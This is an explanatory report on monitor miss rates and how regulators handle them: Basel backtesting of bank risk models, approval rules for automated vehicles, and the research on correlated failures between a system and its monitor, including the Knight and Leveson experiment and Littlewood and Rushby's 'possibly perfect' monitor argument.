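The multiplier alone gives banks little reason to overestimate risk. With normally distributed results, an estimate that is 10 percent too high raises the chance of a green result from 89 to 99 percent. But if the risk figure used for capital is too high by the same proportion, the bank needs about 8 percent more capital on average, even with fewer penalties. An estimate that is 12 percent too low produces exceptions on 2 percent of days, and the bank needs about 4 percent less capital despite the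 penalties. Banks that overestimate risk must therefore have other reasons, such as avoiding questions from supervisors or protecting their permission to use the model.

Overestimating risk makes the bank hold extra capital and makes the backtest less sensitive. If value at risk is 50 percent too high, normally distributed losses exceed it about once in 16 years. The true risk could then grow by half without the model's estimate changing, and the exception rate would only rise to the expected 1 percent.

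Supervisors could also investigate banks with too few exceptions, but they would need more than one year of data, because a correct model has zero exceptions in 8 percent of years. But two exceptions in 7,354 days are far too few to be due to chance.

### Adoption in 2026

The zones and desk limits were still in the Basel standard at the end of August 2026, but the European Union, Britain and the United States had not yet put the desk test into effect. Banks there that use internal models are still subject to the older multipliers of 3 to 4.

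In the EU, the new rules are due to apply from January 1, 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) would make the attribution test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029, so a desk that fails it could keep using its model. The Commission explains that several desks had failed even though their models were not necessarily deficient. Its summary of the changes does not mention backtesting. Banks whose capital requirements rise under the new rules may also apply a temporary discount that offsets the increase. The European Parliament and the Council could object to the measures during a three-month scrutiny period, extendable by another three.

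British banks may keep their existing models until January 1, 2028, when they must switch to the new rules for models. The PRA's *CP9/26* (2026) proposes that the attribution test remain non-binding for the first three years instead of one, though desks would still have to pass the backtest. The regulator writes that "a surprisingly small number of firms" had planned to use internal models.

US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. It would make the standardized approach the default and allow models only with supervisory approval for each trading desk, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). The proposal did not make clear when the rules would first apply.

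The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), a Basel reform, introduced the desk tests. A bank that expects to fail them, or finds them too expensive, can use the standardized approach from the start. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules in their home countries, both did so, as Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. The EU's temporary relief has done little to encourage banks to use models, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*.

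The standardized approach can require much more capital, however. *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), by ISDA, a trade association that represents derivatives dealers, estimates that the American proposal would raise the capital requirement by about 89 percent if banks used the standardized approach for everything, and by about 30 percent if they used the models that supervisors currently approve. On those figures, banks would need about 45 percent more capital without models than with them. That increase is larger than the one-third penalty for landing in the red zone, so losing the model may be a greater threat to many banks than the penalty.

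## Road vehicles: permits, safety cases and diagnostic coverage

Regulators of automated road vehicles have no equivalent of the table that bank supervisors published in advance, under which a bank must hold more capital if its risk model misses too many losses. Most of them ask the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough, and then decide whether to accept the argument. There are fixed numbers for matters such as electronic faults, test mileage and how long a driver may look away, but none limits how often a vehicle may overlook a pedestrian.

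### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules also cover cars that drive themselves on a highway but may ask a person to take over. They come in two versions with a shared technical basis (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and each of them accepts approvals granted by the others. The European Union and Japan are expected to apply the regulation. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

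Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026) gives governments six months from July 30 to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

Under both versions, the automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer supports that claim in four ways:

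- It runs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and correcting hazards from development to retirement, which auditors check.
- It writes a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence.
- It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads.
- It monitors vehicles in service and reports serious events to the authorities.

According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley similarly concluded in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft template contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The template therefore sets no maximum miss rate for any of the vehicle's monitors.

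### Detecting faults and unsuitable conditions

The manufacturer must describe the roads, speeds, weather and light in which its system can drive. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, largely determine how freely the vehicle can operate. To stay within this domain safely, the vehicle has to monitor its own condition and its surroundings.

A proposed explanation in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* applies the requirement on the vehicle's own condition to any failure that reduces the system's ability to drive. This includes warnings from other systems, such as the brakes, faults within the driving system, such as a dead camera, and faults that trigger no warning signal but that a driver would notice. For example, a driver can feel a loose wheel through the steering, but an automated car will detect it only if engineers designed it to check for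 the vibration. The manufacturer is responsible for justifying the percentage of such faults that the vehicle detects.

According to a summary by the French transport directorate DGITM (2022), the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to anticipate when they will leave their permitted conditions, for example because of rain, fading light, fog or missing lane markings.

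Late detection counts as a miss too. Suppose a car may drive itself at 100 kilometers per hour only while visibility is at least 150 meters. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 meters per second squared, it needs 91 meters to stop. If fog cuts visibility by 5 meters every second, then about 12 seconds after visibility falls below 150 meters, the car can no longer stop within the distance it can see. A monitor that recognizes the fog 15 seconds after that limit is crossed is too late, even though the log will record a detection.

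The usual fallback is a stop, which the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition. The rules distinguish features that may hand control to a person in the vehicle from those that never need one. If that person does not respond, the vehicle must stop by itself, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their permitted conditions.

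The draft requires the car to assess continuously whether the person is awake and correctly seated, so that it can check that they are ready before handing over control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supports the check but wants clearer definitions of both terms. After a miss, the car gives control to someone who cannot drive, and after a false alarm, it stops on the road although a capable driver was available.

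In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group proposed tightening the handover rules. The person would have to be physically able to reach the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. If time ran out first, the car would cancel the handover and stop. The United Kingdom also asked whether the driving feature should remain available after an emergency stop, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). If it does, a passenger might restart a car whose fault is still present.

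### How much testing is enough

The manufacturer must show that its tests cover the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. The regulation's term for this is "coverage", which is unrelated to the diagnostic coverage of hardware faults.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the regulation's main provisions. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind the claim of reasonable coverage. The tests must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. They must also include situations that the vehicle's monitors have to detect so that it can start its fallback. An authority can reject a safety case if the coverage is insufficient.

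The regulation requires numbers but lets the manufacturer choose them. Suppose one company lists 1,000 situations and tests 95 percent of them, while another lists 200 and tests 99 percent. The second company has the higher score, but it has tested only 198 situations, while the first has tested 950. An authority can compare the two only if it examines how each company made its list.

Passing a test once is also weak evidence of the miss rate in that situation. If a car stops correctly in all 20 runs with a failed camera, the result supports a miss rate below 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Simulation can supply thousands of runs, and the regulation requires the manufacturer to show that its simulations are credible.

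An application can continue after a collision during testing. Under a proposed clarification in SAE's *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer would analyze the cause of any collision in its road tests. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had addressed the problem.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that in late September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no corresponding assessment, and assessments that have no corresponding requirement. An authority could therefore approve a vehicle without a defined way to check that it meets every requirement.

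### Reports from service

After approval, the manufacturer must report events above certain thresholds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that some draft thresholds are too broad. An injury that needs "medical attention" might be one for which a passenger buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and a vehicle might be towed after a minor bump that broke a sensor. Like other service records, these reports leave out the misses that end without harm.

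The European Commission tested several measures for identifying danger before a crash, using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead performed best, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time.

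Because crashes are rare, most alerts based on this measure would be false. If the measurements follow normal distributions, a threshold that catches 80 percent of crashes would also flag about 20 percent of normal driving. On average, 10,000 trips with one crash would produce 0.8 correct alerts and 2,000 false ones. Analysts can use such a measure to tell whether a fleet is becoming riskier, but it is a poor basis for grounding a particular vehicle.

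### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates autonomous vehicles in stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which lets the public use the vehicle. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

| Permit | Who or what watches the system | Main conditions |
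|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver behind the wheel | Insurance, driver training, reports of collisions |
| Driverless testing | The vehicle's own monitors, with a remote link to staff | A safe stop after a failure, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | The vehicle's own monitors | Evidence from testing, a data recorder, certified ability to obey traffic law |

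The revised rules the DMV proposed in April 2025 add mileage conditions. A company needs 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can apply to test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before deployment. For heavy trucks, each figure is 500,000 miles.

Driving these required distances does not prove a particular level of safety. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a dangerous error, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about one in 17,000 miles. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles, so showing that a car does no worse would take about 240 million miles without a death. The test provides even less evidence about how the car responds to rare hazards. If a child runs into the road once every 10,000 miles, the car will face about five such cases in 50,000 miles, and five correct responses would show only that its miss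 rate is below 45 percent at the same confidence level.

Companies that test with a driver have also had to report disengagements, which occur when the driver takes over or the system switches itself off. The count is easy to misread because it depends partly on how readily drivers intervene. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles, and its drivers catch 98 percent of the errors. In 500,000 miles they will make 49 necessary interventions and miss one error. A second company that uses the same software but tells its drivers to intervene sooner might report 200 disengagements. It would appear four times worse, although its drivers may miss fewer errors. Neither report would include the drivers' miss rate, which can be high when drivers stop paying attention, as one did before Uber's fatal test crash in 2018.

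Moving from the first permit to the second removes the driver as a monitor. In the example, the driver missed one error every 500,000 miles. If the vehicle's own monitor misses 10 percent of the same errors, it will miss one every 100,000 miles, which is five times as often, even though the driving software has not changed. A low disengagement rate suggests the software makes few errors, but the DMV also needs evidence that the vehicle can handle the errors its driver used to catch.

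The 2025 proposal replaces the annual disengagement report with more frequent data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. It also lets the DMV restrict a permit instead of suspending it, for example by limiting how many vehicles operate, how fast they drive, or where and in what weather they run. If a company's cars stop unexpectedly in heavy rain, the DMV could keep them off the road in rain and let them operate otherwise.

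No fixed number of failures triggers such a restriction. In October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. This fallback caused part of the harm, because pulling over is safe only if the system has correctly detected that nobody is under the car. The DMV found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver.

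### Britain and the US federal government

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires safety principles that aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself sets no maximum miss rate. A company must take responsibility for how each vehicle drives, and the authorities can change, suspend or withdraw the authorization. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services before then.

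In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked whether the UN draft would conflict with the federal standards. The basic conflict is that American law requires those standards to be objective, and a requirement to drive like a careful human is not objective unless someone defines how to measure it.

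As a result, the United States, which has the strictest demand for measurable standards, has no federal safety standard for automated driving. NHTSA does require reports of certain crashes, and in 2026 it asked to renew that program with lighter reporting duties. In July 2026 it also began updating its voluntary guidance, including chapters on safety cases and driverless deployment, and it is accepting comments until July 2027.

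### Coverage targets for electronic hardware

Carmakers use fixed numerical targets for electronic faults. These come from ISO 26262, an international standard that most of the industry follows, though no general law requires it. The hardware targets depend on each hazard's risk level, which engineers rate from A to D based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. Unintended full braking on a highway would usually get a high level.

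| Risk level | Single faults: minimum score | Latent faults: minimum score | Dangerous hardware failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | None |
| B (recommended) | 90% | 60% | Under 100 |
| C | 97% | 80% | Under 100 |
| D | 99% | 90% | Under 10 |

One score covers faults that can cause danger by themselves because no monitor catches them. The other covers latent faults, which cause harm only in combination with another fault. The manufacturer calculates both scores from component failure rates and estimates of what each monitor detects. Fault-injection tests can support those estimates. If a design misses a target, the engineers normally improve the monitor or the hardware before production. The scores can serve as evidence in a safety case, but they are not enough by themselves to get a vehicle permission to drive on the road.

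Suppose a braking computer has 400 faults per billion hours, and a circuit that monitors it has 100. The monitor catches all but 4 of the computer's 400 faults. The single-fault score is

1 − 4/500 = 99.2 percent,

which meets level D. A fault in the monitor does not affect braking directly, but it leaves the computer unchecked. If a test at each start finds 60 of the monitor's 100 faults, the other 40 remain latent. The latent-fault score leaves out the 4 faults already counted:

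1 − 40/(500 − 4) = 91.9 percent.

This also meets level D. Without the test at each start, all 100 monitor faults would be latent, and the score would fall to 79.8 percent, slightly too low even for level C.

The third target limits the total rate of dangerous failures. The 4 uncaught faults contribute 4 dangerous failures per billion hours, and a latent monitor fault followed by a computer fault adds less than 0.1 over a typical car's life. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have about 1.6 such failures a year.

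The 99 percent score differs from diagnostic coverage because its denominator includes all faults in the safety-related hardware, even those that could never cause danger. Suppose 200 of the computer's 400 faults are harmless, and the monitor misses 4 of the 200 dangerous ones. The computer's diagnostic coverage is then 98 percent, but the single-fault score is still 99.2 percent.

Neither figure includes pedestrians the software misses while all the hardware is working. If a car has to recognize a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours and its software misses 1 in 100,000, it will miss 100 per billion hours, about 25 times the rate of dangerous hardware failures in the example. Eliminating those hardware failures would remove only about 4 percent of the combined total.

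A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Under it, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and look for conditions that cause errors. It has no equivalent of the 99 percent target. Component makers can estimate how often a chip breaks from many years of data on similar chips, but how often a system misperceives pedestrians depends on the software, the city and the weather.

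### When the driver is the monitor

In many new cars, software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches it. UN Regulation No. 171 covers these driver control assistance systems. According to its text on EUR-Lex, they never replace the driver, who remains responsible for the vehicle. The car therefore uses a camera to monitor the driver.

The original regulation, which took effect in 2024, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Amendments in 2025 allowed hands-free driving on highways and maneuvers that the system starts itself, such as lane changes. Cars with these features must check that the driver is watching the road, since they can no longer rely on hand contact, and must notify the driver before starting a maneuver.

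If the driver looks away for about five seconds at normal speeds, the car must warn them. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings become stronger, and the car must eventually slow to a stop. At 130 kilometers per hour, the car covers 180 meters in those first five seconds.

Even if the camera works perfectly, the limit allows some inattention without a warning. A driver who looks away for four seconds, ten times an hour, is not watching for 1.1 percent of the time and never gets a warning. If the system makes a dangerous error that needs an immediate response once in 1,000 hours, such an error will coincide with a glance away about once in 90,000 hours. A shorter limit would reduce that risk, but drivers also need to look at mirrors and instruments, and frequent false alarms might lead them to cover the camera.

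To get approval, the manufacturer must show an independent technical service that the car detects when a driver looks away or, where required, lets go of the wheel. The regulation sets time limits for the warnings but does not limit the share of inattentive drivers the camera may miss. The choice of test drivers can strongly affect the result, because current cameras have trouble with some lighting and eyewear, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation acknowledges. If a camera misses 1 percent of distracted drivers without sunglasses and 40 percent of those with them, and one in ten distracted drivers wears them, its overall miss rate is 4.9 percent, but the rate for a driver who always wears sunglasses is 40 percent on every trip.

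The camera also measures where the driver is looking, which is not the same as whether they are paying attention. Someone can stare at the road while thinking about an argument at work, and a test in which participants are told to look at a phone will not detect that problem.

Drowsiness warnings are an exception to the lack of numbers, because EU law limits their miss rate. Since 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a drowsiness warning, which the manufacturer must test with human participants. On average, the system must detect more than 40 percent of the cases in which a participant is very sleepy, so it can miss nearly 60 percent and still pass. That limit would be far too lenient for a system whose safety depended on an alert driver. A car must pass the test to get type approval, but passing gives it no additional permission for hands-free driving.

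### Safety cases or fixed limits

A fixed limit works well for a narrow task. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on highways without supervision, originally only up to 60 kilometers per hour, according to the text on MarkLines. Later amendments raised the limit to 130. When another car cuts in, subject to some conditions about visibility, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to impact is greater than

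*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in meters per second. For a difference of 40 kilometers per hour, that is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 meters. Any test engineer can measure whether the car passes.

No one has a comparable formula for driving through a city. A list of fixed tests would have to include cyclists, construction workers, fallen branches and hand signals, and manufacturers could tune their vehicles to pass it. A safety case lets a slow shuttle and a highway truck use different evidence for different hazards. Unlike a pass mark, it also requires the manufacturer to explain why its tests represent the real world. As the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out, NHTSA has acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards do not yet exist. If regulators set a number now, they might choose one that is easy to measure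 but has little to do with safety.

The same trade group still objects to the lack of a threshold, arguing that the rules don't define how careful a "competent and careful" driver is or how much testing is enough. Under UNECE's proposed guidance, manufacturers should explain how they compare a vehicle with such a driver, and no approach is presumed to be better than another. One company could compare its vehicle with the average driver and another with a sober, attentive one. If drunk and distracted drivers cause a large share of crashes, the second standard is much harder to meet.

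Carmakers have an interest in a clear threshold because it would give them some protection in court, but the lack of one affects the regulator just as much. Without a limit, an official who doubts a safety case has to show that its argument is weak, even though the company knows the vehicle far better. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft expects. Because the countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognize each other's approvals, a lenient decision in one of them could put a vehicle on the roads of many others.

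Document audits can also miss problems that a road test would find. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), commenting on a draft of the earlier European rule, argued that an audit alone cannot show that a car follows another country's traffic rules, and called for checks in real driving there. China plans more detailed national provisions based on the UN template, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), so some countries may add the tests that the common text leaves out.

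The argument for more measurement gets stronger as vehicles' decisions become harder to explain. Some manufacturers now use a single neural network for the whole process from camera image to steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned in October 2026 that such systems give little insight into their decisions and make accidents hard to investigate. If engineers can't argue from the design that a vehicle will detect a pedestrian, the safety case has to rely more on counts of how often it does.

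A safety case can include numerical targets. The European rule of 2022 gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative, non-binding criterion for the whole vehicle. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running ten hours a day would need about eight years without a death to demonstrate it. A target for an individual monitor is easier to test. A manufacturer could state that its car fails to detect the end of its permitted conditions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, and support this with 3,000 independent, representative demands in simulation and a smaller number on the road. If the approval also stated which miss rate in service would lead to a lower speed limit or a smaller operating area, the authority would have a threshold to enforce, and the manufacturer could still choose how to meet it.

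## Why a monitor can fail together with the system it watches

A carmaker can test its monitor on thousands of staged demands, but on the road the driving system's own failures create the demands. Safety therefore depends on how often the monitor misses when this particular system has just failed:

P(unhandled failure) = P(system fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the system has failed).

This formula always holds because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. As a shortcut, engineers often measure the two rates separately and multiply them. This gives the right answer only if the two events are independent, meaning that a system failure does not change the probability of a miss.

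Suppose a system fails in 1 of 1,000 situations, and its monitor misses 1 of 1,000 dangers in a separate test. If the two are independent, one situation in a million ends in an unhandled failure. But suppose a tenth of the system's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, so its miss rate when the system fails is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009.

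Unhandled failures then occur in about 1 situation in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the shortcut predicts. If engineers cut the monitor's separately measured miss rate to 1 in 10,000, the 0.1009 would fall only to 0.1001, but removing half of the shared causes would cut the risk nearly in half.

### What a system and its monitor can share

| Shared element | Example of a joint failure |
|---|---|
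| Sensor | Mud on a camera hides a pedestrian from the driving software and the monitor |
| Power | One faulty supply shuts down both computers |
| Software | Both programs call the same faulty routine to calculate distance |
| Specification | Both teams work from a document with the wrong braking distance for wet roads |
| Training data | Both networks learned from images without wheelchairs |
| Designers | The same engineer forgets the same special case twice |
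| Hard cases | Fog hides an obstacle from two unrelated sensors |

Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that duplicating equipment guards against physical failures of individual channels, but not against a design fault that every channel repeats. Nuclear plants therefore commonly use channels of different designs. Each reads the plant's data separately and can shut the reactor down.

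Some monitors are designed to use the same inputs as the machine-learned component they watch. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) uses these inputs to predict how risky the component's output is. Such a monitor can learn which inputs tend to cause errors. But if a camera fails to capture an obstacle, neither the component nor the monitor receives any information about it.

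A monitor that reads the values inside a neural network depends even more closely on that network. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, such a monitor missed nearly every error in heavy noise, when the detector was wrong on most images.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Two programs can fail together even if they share no parts and their programmers never met. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why with a model. In the model, a large population of programmers all write a program for the same task, and θ(*x*) is the share of their programs that fail on input *x*. The average of θ over all inputs in actual use is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails.

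Two programs chosen independently both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, therefore,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance in difficulty across inputs is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict, even though the programmers worked independently.

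Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard and a tenth of the programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs picked at random both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 input in 10,000. This is the same rate of joint failure as when a tenth of the system's failures disable the monitor, but here there is no shared part for an engineer to find.

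In the same model, voting can make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programs fail on a very hard input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs will fail on it 65 percent of the time.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. Each method has its own θ, and

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A × average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

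The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. An ideal monitor would have a negative covariance with the system it watches.

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates is justified only if very few inputs are hard for both. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for each program, and each fails on a tenth of those. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and multiplying the rates predicts that both fail on 1 in a million. If half of the hard inputs are the same, both fail on 1 in 20,000. To reach 1 in a million, only 1 in 100 of the hard inputs may be the same. Engineers rarely know the overlap, and *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby,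 2012) notes that it is difficult to estimate.

### The common-cause factor

For hardware, engineers often describe the dependence between failures with a single number called the beta factor. Brissaud and Oliveira define it as the probability that, when one channel fails, all the other working channels fail in the same way at the same time. In their examples, they assume values from 2 to 10 percent.

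Suppose each of two identical channels is out of action 1 time in 1,000, and beta is 5 percent. Both are out with a probability of about

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051,

or 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of this comes from the first term. A third identical channel would therefore add little protection, because the common cause would disable it too.

The beta factor is useful because it keeps engineers from claiming a 1 in a million chance of joint failure. But it is used in a calculation about random hardware faults, and its value of 5 percent is an assumption. A single factor can be badly wrong for software, because some pairs of programs share far more failures than others.

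### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's 1980s experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. The task came from a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

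The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each got a different set, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

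The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of the tests. At least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and three or more did so in 704. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected numbers would have been about 127 and less than one. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Program 8 failed in 323 tests, and program 20 failed in every one of those. If engineers had used program 20 as a backup for program 8, it would have failed every time they needed it, even though it was right in 99.9 percent of all tests. Other pairs failed almost independently. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

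Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer after rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at both universities made these shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than misunderstandings that many people share.

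### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program, and some of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no strict development process, that 200 test cases were far too few for life-critical software, and that better methods would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

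In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 test cases were only an entry check, run after the programmers' own testing. Their programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though Knight and Leveson conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs.

Their strongest reply is that two different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input, so the critics' low count of identical faults is no evidence of independence. The UCLA team had not published a statistical test of independence. A later NASA experiment did test it, with 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's. The NASA group, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

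The programs had at most about 1,000 lines and all solved one problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, so the tenfold excess of joint failures may not apply elsewhere.

Using multiple versions still reduced failures in the experiment. A single program failed in 7 of 10,000 tests on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed in 4 of 100,000, a reduction of about 18-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. According to Littlewood and Rushby, Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls for many years, apparently without a critical failure in the systems that use it. In their review *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence of some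 benefit but no agreement on its size.

The question has become practical again because language models can write additional versions of a program at much lower cost. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, versions from one language model are like programs from a population of programmers with the same education. If the model tends to misread a certain requirement, a hundred versions may contain the same mistake. Versions from different models might share fewer mistakes, but engineers would have to measure how often they fail together.

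### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the monitor and the system fail independently. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hardwired and much simpler.

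Instead of estimating how often the simple system fails, they ask how likely it is to have any design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. If it has none, they call it perfect. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument then has four steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, it handles every demand, so the pair cannot fail.
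2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex system does.
3. The pair can therefore fail only if the complex system fails on this demand and the simple system is imperfect.
4. A design is either perfect or not, whatever the demand. Once *p*_A is known, the simple system's imperfection does not change the chance that the complex system fails on this particular demand.

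The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B. Hard inputs can't invalidate this limit, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses everything. If *p*_A is 1 in 1,000 and *p*_B is 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

In practice, assessors don't know either probability exactly, and their doubts may be connected. If the complex system fails in a test, they may suspect that both teams misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that such a common fault exists, and assume that both systems then fail:

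P(pair fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B, approximately.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which British nuclear guidance also recommends as the limit for claims about common-cause faults. With the earlier values, the result is 2 in 100,000. Even if engineers reduced *p*_A and *p*_B to 1 in 10,000 each, the result would still be just above 1 in 100,000, because *C* would account for nearly all of it.

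For a monitor that watches a continuously running system, the corresponding limit is

unhandled failures per hour ≤ *M* + *F* × *p*_B,

where *F* is the system's own failure rate and *M* is the rate of failures in parts that it shares with the monitor. If *F* is 1 in 100,000 hours and *p*_B is 1 in 1,000, their product is 1 in 100 million hours. A shared sensor that fails dangerously once in 10 million hours would add ten times as much risk.

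To claim that a monitor is possibly perfect, engineers need a precise specification of what it must detect and good reasons to believe that the specification captures the real danger. They also need a proof, preferably checked by computer, that the monitor meets the specification, and tests without a single failure. If the proof or the final tests reveal a fault, they have to abandon the claim and replace the monitor.

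Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*_B from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience in assessing this probability. This is the main weakness of the proposal. Engineers can't count how often one particular design is imperfect the way they can count a monitor's misses, so *p*_B is a matter of expert judgment, much like the credit that ARP4754B gives for independent functions.

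False alarms need a separate argument. The proof covers only the property the monitor checks, so a flawless program that brakes when the radar shows an object within 20 meters will still miss a pedestrian the radar doesn't register. Littlewood and Rushby accept that a property may match the real danger better on some demands than on others, so engineers have to measure reliability rather than claim perfection. The problem of hard inputs therefore still applies to a monitor that recognizes pedestrians.

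In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which can fail, but only extremely rarely.

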